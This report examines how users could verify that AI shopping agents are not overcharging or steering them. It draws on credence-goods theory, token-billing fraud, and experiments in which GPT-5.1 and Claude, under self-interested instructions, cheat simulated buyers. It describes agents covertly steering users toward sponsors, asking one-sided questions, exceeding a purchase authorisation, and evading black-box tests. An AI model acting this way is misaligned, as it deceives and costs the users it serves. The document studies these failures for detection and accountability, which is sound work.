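# How a user can verify that an AI agent is not manipulating or overcharging them

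## What a user would have to check, and whom the agent may be serving

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions for a user as well as answering questions. It can search the web, compare offers, fill in forms, pay, and use other services for parts of the job. The user sees little beyond the result, the charge, and perhaps a few sentences of explanation. The steps in between run on computers that belong to firms with their own interests. Verification means getting evidence about those steps that the user can rely on without trusting the firm that vouches for them.

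In late 2026, people are using AI agents to buy things, but these agents account for very little trade. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops and books travel, in September, and more than 10 million people had used it by late October, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payment firm Stripe (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Link carries only part of Stripe's agent sales. The consultancy Bain estimated that agents made 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, and 0.2% by value (iProUP, 2026, *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday*). In the United States, 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but 23% trust it to handle the transaction, according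 to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026).

### The parties and the money

The operator is the firm that offers the agent to the user and writes its instructions. The provider runs the underlying model and charges for its use. One firm can be both. Meta, for example, offers Muse and owns Muse Spark, the model behind it. The sellers are businesses such as airlines and shops, and some may be sponsors, which pay to have their products favoured.

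An operator can be paid in several ways, and each gives it a different reason to depart from the user's interest. If it charges a flat subscription, it keeps more of the money by doing less work per task or using a cheaper model. If it bills by the token, the piece of text (often part of a word) in which models read and write, it earns more from longer jobs. Some operators sell credits instead, which make it harder to see how the price relates to the work. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Manus, an agent service, charged $19 a month in 2025 for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks, and that users can rarely work out what a single task cost.

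A commission gives an agent's operator a reason to complete sales and, if it is a percentage, to favor expensive ones. Muse has a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month, and Mark Zuckerberg also expects Meta to profit by "taking a small fee from transactions", as quoted in International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. The merchant would pay that fee, not the shopper. Meta is also considering a fee when Muse saves the user money. That seems closer to the user's interests, but someone would have to decide what she would otherwise have paid. Commissions look likely to spread, since eight in ten merchants in a survey expect to pay them on agent sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*.

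A merchant can pay a commission without being a sponsor. If every airline pays the same 2%, the operator gains nothing by preferring one over another at the same fare. But it does gain by preferring an airline that pays 5% over one that refuses to pay. The user normally doesn't see either airline's contract.

Advertising is the remaining route, and so far the large firms have handled it cautiously. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects their official positions as of May 2026. OpenAI places labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some users and states that they do not influence the answers. Anthropic promises no advertising in its assistant Claude. Meta says that Muse carries none either, according to Digiday's *Imagining the ad business hiding inside Meta's Muse*. A later check could test the firms against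 these statements, but the statements themselves are not evidence that the answers are free of advertisers' influence.

### One flight and six claims

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book her a one-way flight from Chicago to Lisbon on a certain Friday: nonstop if possible, with one checked bag, for no more than $700. A small travel firm operates the agent, rents the model from a large AI company and passes the token charges on to Ana. Twenty minutes later she has a $612 receipt from an airline and a $3.00 bill for 300,000 tokens at $10 per million. The agent reports that it compared 38 flights and chose this one because it is nonstop, includes the bag and lands before noon.

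If Ana has had honest service, six claims are true.

1. The bill matches the work done. The model really processed 300,000 tokens on her task.
2. The work was needed. A competent search takes about that much, without repeated queries or padding.
3. The promised model did it. The provider ran the model named on the bill and not a cheaper one.
4. No payment tilted the options or the advice.
5. The price was no higher than other buyers were offered for the same seat at the same time.
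6. The agent stayed within its authorisation. It bought one ticket under $700 and did nothing else with her card or her accounts.

Ana can check part of claim 6 herself, since her card statement shows a single charge of $612. The rest is harder to check. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them ties the charge to the user's task.

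Ana can't check claim 5 from her receipt alone, because the receipt shows only her price and the claim is about prices that other people saw. If she looks up the flight that evening and finds it for $580, the airline may have cut the fare in the meantime. She needs a quote for the same seat, on the same terms, from about the same minute, preferably one that somebody else requested, in case the seller tailored the price to her.

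### Overcharging

Overcharging means making the user pay for work not done, for work not needed, for a better model than the one used, or at a price above what was available. It is the failure of claims 1, 2, 3 or 5. (Economists who study repair shops and doctors have separate names for several of these frauds.)

Sun and colleagues write the token side of this as a subtraction. Leaving aside the provider's ordinary margin, its extra profit is

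*(tokens billed × rate of the promised model) − (tokens run × rate of the model served)*

with a matching pair of terms for calls to outside tools. Put invented numbers into Ana's bill. If the model ran only 200,000 tokens, and the provider served a model worth $4 per million instead of $10, then the work was worth $0.80 and she paid $3.00. Of the $2.20 difference, $1.00 went on tokens that never existed and $1.20 on the swap of models for the tokens that did.

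The subtraction catches padding only if someone first decides which tokens count as work. Sun and colleagues distinguish a provider that reports too many tokens from one that adds filler to the model's reasoning or inserts a prompt asking it to think in as many steps as it can. With the added prompt, the model does generate every token on the bill, so a perfect count would confirm claim 1 without testing claim 2.

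Ana cannot count the tokens herself, because many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for this text without showing it in full. For four OpenAI models, Sun and colleagues measured between 25 and 46 of these hidden reasoning tokens for every token of answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the ratio may differ for newer ones. An agent also uses tokens she does not see when it reads web pages, messages other agents and sends instructions to tools. In their position paper, Sun and colleagues argue that providers have the opportunity and the motive to cheat, but they do not show that any particular firm does.

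A $2.20 fraud on a $612 ticket matters little to Ana, even if it earns a lot for a provider with millions of customers. She would lose more from an inflated fare or a poor choice of flight.

### Manipulation

Claim 4 is about the choice of flight. Steering means tilting the options, questions or advice toward an outcome that someone other than the user wants. Some steering is done openly, and it is hard to say when that becomes manipulation.

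*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion instead offers reasons the listener can weigh, and coercion openly removes the listener's other options. The paper treats deception as one kind of manipulation, which works by planting a false belief. A manipulator can also work on a person's desires or mental shortcuts without saying anything false. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this idea to AI, defining AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

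Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that hiddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. He borrows the case of a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, until she cancels out of guilt. The father hides nothing, but this still looks like manipulation. Conversely, a patient may fail to notice what a nurse does during an operation, and nobody would say that the nurse manipulates him. Klenk concludes that what cases of manipulation have in common is carelessness, not concealment.

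The objection shows that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, so hiddenness fails as a strict definition. A definition that covers both hidden and open cases is influence that works by misleading the user or evading her judgement. The father's guilt trip is open, but it counts as manipulation because it evades judgement. The objection is weaker against treating hidden influence as the thing to look for in agents, because a user can at least see open pressure and complain about it, while hidden steering requires verification.

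Agents make many mistakes. In a test by the card company Visa, reported by iProUP, 22 agents each made 15 purchases of televisions, laptops and hair appliances, and only 57% of the purchases suited what the user needed. A poor choice alone is therefore very weak evidence that anyone paid to influence it. Agents also have unintended biases. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which shopping agents favoured products because of their position in a list, which may cost the user money.

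Machine-learning researchers use incentive, intent, covertness and harm as criteria to separate such cases from manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains how the first three apply to a system that may have no mind. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it does not think as a human does. This criterion distinguishes a systematic pattern from chance. Covertness is a useful proxy for manipulation but is sometimes wrong, much as Klenk argues. Harm, in Ana's case, would be a worse flight or a higher fare. On this account, an agent could learn to manipulate even if no one at the operator meant it to, for instance if the operator had tuned it on the commission from its bookings.

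Suppose Ana sees another airline's offer, marked "sponsored", below the flight her agent chose. Under the definition, this advertisement is open influence, not manipulation, because she knows that someone paid for it and can give the offer less weight. Digiday describes a similar hypothetical arrangement for hotels, in which a business can pay to be shown as an alternative to the agent's pick, but not to be the pick. The label applies only to the sponsored offer, however, and is no evidence of how the agent chose the flight above it. A labelled offer can also use manipulative methods. If it has a false countdown clock, it misleads Ana as much as an unlabelled offer with the same clock would.

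Suppose that every sentence in the agent's explanation is true, but the explanation omits a nonstop flight with a bag, landing before noon, that was also on sale for $540. Ana is $72 worse off. Whether this is manipulation depends on why the flight is missing. The airline's website may have failed to load, which would be an honest error. The flight may have been far down a list, and the model may favor options near the top. Or the operator may have told the agent to leave out airlines that pay no commission. That would be manipulation in the full sense, because Ana takes the shortlist for the whole market and has no easy way to learn otherwise. She would read the same explanation in all three cases.

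People tolerate much of this from a human salesman. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. The omission case is a good reason to agree, at least for agents, because Ana asked this one to search in her place, which people don't ask of a salesman.

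Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in a testable way, as the probability that the agent recommends or selects a product when a commercial intervention is in place, minus the probability without it. If the agent would pick the $612 flight in 60 runs out of 100 with the commission deal in force, and in 35 out of 100 without it, the deal's influence is 25 percentage points. This measures steering but not whether the steering was hidden, so it doesn't by itself establish manipulation. Ana can't calculate the difference, because she has only one run and can't switch off the deal to see what the agent would have picked.

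### What each party can see

Her position is close to what engineers call black-box access, where she can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access would also let her examine the computations the model performs on a given task and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds.

The operator of Ana's agent also gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The operator could use it to put partner airlines first whenever fares are within 15% of each other. Qiu and Mei go through the stages at which an agent assembles its working text and find room for commercial influence in the system prompt, stored memories and descriptions of the agent's skills. The choice of tools may matter most. If the operator connects the agent to one booking site but not to its rival, the agent never compares anything that only the rival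 sells, and someone who read the entire system prompt might find no bias in it.

No single firm has the information to vouch for all six claims. Ana's travel firm, the operator, knows its own instructions and commissions, but it rents the model and usually has only black-box access to it, so it may know as little as she does about claims 1 and 3. The provider knows which model it ran and for how many tokens, but may know nothing about the commissions. Only the seller's side knows what other buyers were quoted.

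When an agent is called "open", a user still needs to know whether that refers to the model's weights, the agent's code, its instructions, or the logs of what it did, because an agent can be open in some of these ways and not others. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Qiu and Mei use as their example, is open-source, so anyone can read how it builds its prompts and picks its tools. But its code can still send requests to a closed model, whose weights stay with the provider. Muse's model is proprietary, but users can watch the agent's browser as it works, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*. This gives them a partial view of the log but no access to the weights.

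Different kinds of openness help a user check different claims. If the weights are published, anyone can run the model and study its leanings, but this does not show that the provider used those weights for Ana's booking. Ana could find the rule about partner airlines in a published system prompt, if it is the prompt the operator was using that Friday. A full log of the run would help her check how much work the agent did, whether that work was needed and how far her authorisation extended, if she had reason to believe that nobody had edited the log.

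Ana could also run an open-weight model with open code on her own computer. She would then pay nothing for tokens and know which model she was using. But the fares and web pages would still come from sellers, who can tailor them to influence AI agents. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which doctored web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera, without any payment to Microsoft.

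## Economic theory of services whose buyers cannot judge them

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether she got it. Car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in a strange city are the usual examples. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Later models seemed to contradict one another until Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) unified them in a single framework in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*.

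In the basic version of the theory, a buyer has either a small problem or a large one and doesn't know which. The seller, whom economists call the expert, finds out by diagnosing it. A cheap treatment fixes only small problems, while an expensive one fixes both. The buyer's problem is fixed in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment, so she notices that something is wrong only if she had a large problem and got the cheap treatment.

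That case is undertreatment. An agent undertreats when it uses a model too weak for the task or stops searching too early. Overtreatment is giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, as when an agent takes needless steps or uses the most powerful model to look up one fare. In this literature, overcharging refers only to charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one, which for an agent means billing for work it didn't do. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model overcharges Ana even if that model books her flight just as well, and it also undertreats her if the model bungles the booking.

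Some of an agent's work is harder to judge than a mechanic's. If a mechanic does too little to fix a car, it still won't start, so the owner finds out. But Ana may never know if a weak model missed a better flight to Lisbon, because the one the agent booked still gets her there.

The type of fraud to expect depends on what the buyer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage customer who can't see the repair and pays only if the car runs. A dishonest mechanic does the minor repair and bills for the major one, since doing the major one would raise his costs without earning him more. If the customer asks for the old parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for a replacement he didn't make, but he can still replace a part that was fine. Likewise, if users could verify the exact token count, a dishonest provider would do unnecessary work instead of billing for tokens it never generated.

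### The market in numbers

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) chose numbers for this model so that they could run it in a laboratory, and later experiments with AI models reuse those numbers. Four experts compete for four buyers. Half of the problems are large. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one 6. Each expert posts a whole-number price for each treatment, and a buyer who picks an expert must accept the treatment and pay. A buyer who picks no expert gets 1.6. In the AI version, an expert without customers gets nothing.

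Without safeguards, the expert can give either treatment and charge either price. He earns most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the high price. A buyer who expects this has an even chance of getting 10 or nothing, so she expects to gain 5 minus the price. Since she can get 1.6 by staying out, she will pay at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. An expert who charged 2 would only cover his costs, so competition cannot push the price below 3. Each buyer gets 2 on average and each expert earns 1. Total income is 12.

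Now suppose that the buyer can verify which treatment she got, so the expert has to charge the price that goes with it. He can still give the wrong treatment, and he will favour the one with the larger margin (its price minus its cost). The buyer can work this out from his posted prices:

- If the expensive treatment has the larger margin, everyone gets it. The lowest price that leaves the expert a profit is 7, so the buyer gets 10 − 7 = 3.
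- If the cheap treatment has the larger margin, everyone gets that. The lowest profitable price is 3, and the buyer gets 5 − 3 = 2.
- If the expert posts 3 and 7, he earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. The buyer's problem is always solved, she pays 5 on average, and she gets 5.

Experts who don't offer equal margins lose their customers. Total income is 24, the most this market can produce, because a solved problem is worth 10 and the right treatment costs 4 on average.

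Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but can charge either price. He gives the right treatment, because using the expensive treatment on a small problem would only raise his costs, and he charges everyone the high price. Competition drives that price down to 5, so he loses 1 on each large problem and makes 3 on each small one. Total income is again 24.

| Market | Predicted price | Buyer gets | Expert earns | Total income | Remaining fraud |
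|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | Undertreatment, overcharging |
| Verifiable treatment | 3 and 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 | None |
| Liability | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 | Overcharging |

Under liability, experts overcharge every buyer who has a small problem, but buyers pay the same on average as in the honest market because competition lowers prices enough to offset the overcharging. Buyers do worse when each faces a single seller. For that case, Dulleck and colleagues predict a price of 8 under liability and prices of 6 and 10 with verifiable treatment. The seller still solves the problems but keeps most of the gain. An agent could therefore be honest about what Ana needs and still charge her a lot for it.

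### Equal margins as a sign of honesty

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that in the market with verifiable treatment, experts who care only about money treat their customers honestly, regardless of the particular numbers. An expert with unequal margins sells the same treatment whatever the diagnosis, so some buyers get a treatment that fails or costs more than necessary. Switching to equal margins eliminates that waste, and the expert can set prices to keep part of the saving, so even a monopolist would choose equal margins in their model.

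This suggests that a buyer should inspect the expert's incentives instead of his behaviour. Ana cannot reconstruct the agent's search, but someone could tell her how its operator makes money. If the operator earns the same whatever the agent recommends, it has no financial reason to mislead her about which option is best.

Suppose her travel firm charges a flat $15 per booking and takes nothing from airlines. It then has no reason to steer her toward one flight over another. But if the $15 also has to cover the cost of the search, the firm's margin shrinks as it searches more. Charging the $15 and passing on token costs without a markup would equalise the firm's margins, but not the model provider's.

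A 5% commission from every airline earns an agent $30.60 on Ana's $612 ticket and $27 on a $540 one. A fixed sum per ticket, the same from every airline, would remove the difference. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give travel agents as an example of sellers with similar margins on everything they sell, and they count bonuses from suppliers as part of the margin. An agent's user would have to count them too, because an airline's year-end bonus for high sales can bias the advice as much as a commission on each ticket.

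*Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) compares monitoring what an expert tells his client with regulating his prices. In the model, a single expert sets his prices and chooses a diagnostic test, and a monitor may force him to report the result truthfully. When the expert sets the prices, more monitoring never makes the client better off, because once his advice is believable enough, he can charge so much that she gains nothing from it. If a regulator sets the prices instead, equal margins with full disclosure give the highest total welfare.

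A lower price can hurt the buyer if it makes the margins unequal. In the example market, cutting the price of the cheap treatment from 3 to 2 would leave the expert no profit on it, so he would give everyone the expensive treatment at 7, and the buyer would get 3 instead of 5. But Hu and Lei's argument against monitoring applies to a single seller, and an operator with close competitors might not be able to raise its prices in this way.

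### What the result assumes

The equal-margin result rests on several assumptions, some of which fit AI agents badly. One is that buyers know the experts' costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption. Ana doesn't know what it costs the provider to generate a token or what the airlines pay her travel firm, so she can't calculate margins from a price list. I think this is the biggest obstacle to using the result, and it means she needs someone to disclose the payments or audit them.

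Buyers also have to be alike. If they differ, a seller can offer them different deals. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) shows that the seller then varies how much advice it gives them. When buyers differ mainly in how much it costs to serve them properly, some get more quality than they need.

A third assumption is that the buyer is committed to an expert once that expert has made a diagnosis. Ana could instead pay to take the agent's recommendation to a second agent, or have one agent decide how much work the task needs and another do it. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) finds that splitting diagnosis and treatment between two parties can always achieve the best possible outcome in its model. This presumably works only if the two parties don't share the proceeds.

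Finally, the theory assumes that experts will be honest if they earn the same margin whichever service they sell. Equal margins remove a reason to lie without giving experts a reason to be honest or make an effort. The basic model also omits the effort of diagnosis, which is most of the work for an agent that searches and compares options.

When Dulleck and colleagues ran the market with 936 students, verifiability did much less than the theory predicts. In the version where each buyer faced one seller, liability raised efficiency from below 20% to above 80%, while verifiability made no significant difference. Sellers seldom posted prices with equal margins, and most posted prices that rewarded undertreatment. Even at prices of 4 and 8, where the margins are equal, the overtreatment rate was 38%. In the market without safeguards, 27% of the sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds,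 against their own financial interest.

### AI agents on both sides of the market

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play all four experts and all four buyers. They gave the experts one of four instructions, which either set no objective or told them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between expert and buyer, or to maximise the two sides' joint payoff. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of instruction and safeguard. They also ran 16-round markets, 15 per condition, in which buyers either could or could not recognise an expert they had used before. Each expert decided in advance how it would treat every buyer, so its intentions were recorded even if no buyer chose it.

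In the single-round markets without safeguards, experts with no objective and experts told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and no buyer approached them. Liability brought every buyer into the market, as the theory predicts, but these experts still overcharged.

The buyers' choices were odder when the treatment was verifiable. Experts with no stated objective posted average prices of 4 and 7, which left a margin of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one. A buyer who compared the margins would have expected the cheap treatment every time and a payoff of 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out, yet all the buyers went in. Experts told to maximise their own payoff posted 5 and 9, with equal margins, and no buyer approached them, although honest service at those prices would have been worth 3. Staying away was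 the right choice, because these experts planned to cheat. But the buyers can't have been judging experts by their incentives, or they would also have avoided those who charged 4 and 7. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at the price levels and ignored the margins.

Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most buyers entered the market, but the fraud continued. The table compares the rates of undertreatment in these markets with those among the students in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, whose markets also had four competing sellers.

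| Who played the experts | No safeguards | Buyers recognise experts | Treatment verifiable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

One line of instructions made far more difference than either reputation or verifiability. Both safeguards reduced undertreatment among people, but they had little effect on the GPT-5.1 experts that cheated, perhaps because the buyers gave those experts so little reason not to. A buyer could leave an expert that had failed it, or avoid one whose margins rewarded cheating, but these buyers mostly chose experts with low prices. An expert with any customers typically served about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two in the human markets.

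The effects on income were mixed. When experts maximised their own payoff, being able to recognise them lowered the four buyers' combined income over 16 rounds from $160 to $55, below the $102 they would have made by staying out. When experts had no objective, being able to recognise them raised the buyers' income from $103 to $184. Verifiability lowered total income in one of these comparisons and raised it in another.

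I would not put much weight on the income figures. If experts undertreat every large problem and half of the problems are large, a market can't average more than 12 a round. The markets with self-interested experts and no reputation averaged about 15, so they apparently drew more small problems than large ones. With only 15 markets per condition, some of the effect of reputation on income may be luck. The rates of undertreatment are safer evidence because they don't depend on how many large problems came up.

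The simulation can show how the model's choices change with its instructions, because the rest of the set-up stayed the same. A rate of 100% in the simulation doesn't estimate how often real agents cheat. Erlei and Meub told the model to pretend to be a participant in an experiment and to find a strategy for it. The game had no courts, refunds or public reviews, and cheating meant picking an item from a menu. The results also don't establish how often operators write such instructions, or whether other models would respond to them in the same way.

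### Publishing the agent's objective

If instructions matter this much, an operator might win customers by publishing them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested this with people playing for real money. Participants acting as experts could set prices and choose treatments themselves or delegate both to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In one version, the model always maximised the expert's payoff. In another, the expert picked the model's objective from a list of four. Some buyers saw the objective, and others saw only that the expert had delegated.

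Most experts delegated, and more of them did so when they could choose the objective. They most often chose to maximise their own payoff or the joint payoff. In the market without safeguards, 80% of buyers approached an expert when they could see the chosen objectives, compared with 66% when they couldn't. When the objectives were visible, the share of buyers who went to a model that maximised its owner's payoff fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who went to one that maximised the joint payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The market achieved 74% of its maximum income with the objectives visible and 52% with them hidden.

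The model with hidden self-interest had attracted buyers with low prices. It charged 3 and 5, while the model that maximised the joint payoff charged 4 and 8. But the self-interested model always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5 for it, so its customers could expect to gain nothing. With honest treatment at 4 and 8, they could expect to gain 4. People made much the same mistake as GPT-5.1 did when it played the buyer.

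Without safeguards, experts earned most when the model served only them and buyers couldn't see this, so experts would have a reason not to disclose the model's objective unless a rule required it. Buyers in the experiment could trust that the published objective was the real one because Erlei controlled what the model was told, but Ana has no such assurance about a system prompt that an operator posts on its website. The experts also didn't know that buyers might see their choice, so none picked an objective to impress buyers.

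Even an objective that an agent really follows may still allow some types of fraud. In a simulation where Claude played both experts and buyers and liability was in force, experts told to maximise the joint payoff overcharged 92% of the time. Their instructions allowed this because overcharging moves money from the buyer to the expert without changing the total. A user would need to check whether a published objective rules out each type of fraud.

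Erlei also found a case in which checking margins fails. He gave a self-interested Claude records of 300 human trades and had it sell to people who could verify the treatment. It posted prices of 4 and 8, which leave a margin of 2 on both treatments, so a buyer who checked the margins would have found no reason for it to cheat. About two thirds of buyers approached it, and it gave all of them the cheap treatment, though it earned nothing extra by doing so.

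## Formal limits on what transcripts and tests can show

In Erlei's last experiment, Claude cheated its buyers even though its prices gave it no incentive to. So a user who knows an agent's incentives still needs evidence of how it behaves. That evidence can come from the transcript, which is the full text of her exchange with the agent, or from tests in which someone gives the agent tasks and counts how often it picks each option. Several mathematical results show limits on what either method can establish, and their assumptions indicate what further evidence would help.

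### One transcript, two outcomes

An agent can steer a user by choosing which questions to ask. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, both within the buyer's budget. Li doesn't name the first attribute, so this report calls it "sound".

| | Headphones A | Headphones B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9 | 4 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 |
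| Battery life | 6 | 6 |
| Price | 103 | 114 |

The agent asks two users whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both answer comfort. The first user gives sound a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10. The second user's weights for sound and comfort are swapped, with 0.22 for sound and 0.68 for comfort. Both answers are honest, since each user cares more about comfort than battery life.

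To get the utility of a pair, Li multiplies each score (as a fraction of 10) by the weight the user gives it, adds the results, and subtracts 1/400 for every unit of price above the cheaper pair. B costs 11 more than A, so it loses 0.0275.

- First user, A: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760
- First user, B: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.0275 ≈ 0.525
- Second user, A: 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.530
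- Second user, B: 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.68 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.0275 ≈ 0.801

The agent recommends B to both users. B is the right choice for the second user, but the first would have been better off with A by about 0.24. The two transcripts are identical, so nobody could tell from them which user got the worse pair.

The recommendation is sensible given the user's answer. If a recommender starts out treating every set of weights as equally likely, the answer "comfort" leads it to expect weights of 1/3 for sound, 1/2 for comfort and 1/6 for battery life. With those weights, A is worth 0.60 and B about 0.71. The problem is the question, which compares comfort, B's best attribute, with battery life, on which the two pairs are equal, and leaves out sound, on which A wins.

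Li tested whether a language model would ask such questions for a sponsor. The model wrote its question under one of three instructions, a simulated user answered honestly, and a separate recommender, which didn't know who the sponsor was, chose a product. With a neutral instruction, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. A mild commercial instruction, which mentioned that the platform benefits from one product but asked the model to stay helpful, changed none of the choices. A targeted instruction told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and omit its rival's. This raised the sponsored share to 70%, leaving the user worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

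This is a small synthetic study. All the products follow one template, Li invented the utilities, and no real shoppers took part. The harmful questions came from a model instructed to write them, so the study shows that steering by question can work but doesn't estimate how often agents do it. It also shows that inspecting the recommender alone could miss the steering, because the recommender was unbiased.

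A reader who knows the products can still see from the transcript that a question is one-sided, but can't tell whether it hurt the user or why the agent asked it. Another model judged 20 of the targeted transcripts and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, even in five cases where the user lost more than 0.05. But when asked whether the agent's question covered the main trade-off, it answered no for all 20.

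Whether the one-sided question hurt the user depends on her other preferences, so finding out requires her answer about the attribute the agent left out. Li calculated the largest loss a user could suffer given her first answer, and asked a second, neutral question whenever that loss exceeded 0.05. In the headphones example, the largest possible loss is about 0.53, which a user would suffer if she cared only about sound and got B. The second question cut the average loss in the targeted cases to 0.0008. Finding out why the agent asked a one-sided question requires a paired test, which runs the same task twice, changing only the sponsor.

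### How many checks it takes to catch rare steering

Suppose an agent steers in a share *p* of its sessions, at random, and a checker always recognises steering when it happens. A single check misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, the probability that *n* of them all miss it is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If an agent steers the user in 1% of sessions, 20 checks have an 82% chance of all coming up clean, and 100 checks have a 37% chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the checker needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which means 299 checks. If each check cost the $3.00 that Ana paid for tokens, the total would be $897, more than her ticket. The same 95% chance would take 29 checks if the agent steered in 10% of sessions, and 2,995 if it steered in 0.1%.

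Surgeons face the same problem when they report an operation with no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for more than 30 cases: if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A user with 50 clean bookings can rule out steering in more than about 6% of bookings, but not steering in 2%.

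The formula assumes that the checker recognises every steered session she examines. If she recognises only half of them, she will detect steering in 0.5% of sessions when the true rate is 1%, and she needs 598 checks instead of 299. Recognising steering from one transcript can be impossible, as the headphones example shows.

It also assumes that the checks resemble real use. Repeating Ana's $612 booking 299 times would not expose an agent that steers only on bookings above $2,000. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested with little snow but used where it snows constantly. Suppose an agent steers only in a circumstance that arises in one of 10,000 test sessions but in half of real ones. After 300 tests, its results will almost always be the same as an honest agent's. A bound in the paper implies that any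 method of estimating the share of steered sessions will be off by an average of at least 12 percentage points for one of these two agents.

Each additional test of the same kind would help very little here, but a sample of real sessions would help much more because the circumstance is common in them. No single user has such a sample, but the operator does, and users could build one by pooling their records.

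Developers can also try to predict rare behaviour from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. The forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The method presumably can't predict steering that depends on circumstances unlike any in the test queries.

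### Telling steering from ordinary error

One suspicious session settles little, since it may be an honest mistake. A tester can instead compare how often the agent picks the sponsored product with and without the payment. The number of runs she needs in each group is approximately

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The factor 7.85 reflects a conventional choice of risks: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the payment makes no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

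| Sponsored picks without payment | Sponsored picks with payment | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 19 |
| 35% | 60% | 59 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,531 |
| 40% | 41% | 37,824 |

For rates of 40% and 50%, the top of the fraction is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 and the bottom is 0.01, so the tester needs 7.85 × 49, or about 385 runs in each group. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. A large effect takes few runs to detect, although the formula is rough for groups as small as 19. The second row uses the rates from the earlier example of an airline's commission. In that example, 59 runs with the deal and 59 without it would probably expose the commission.

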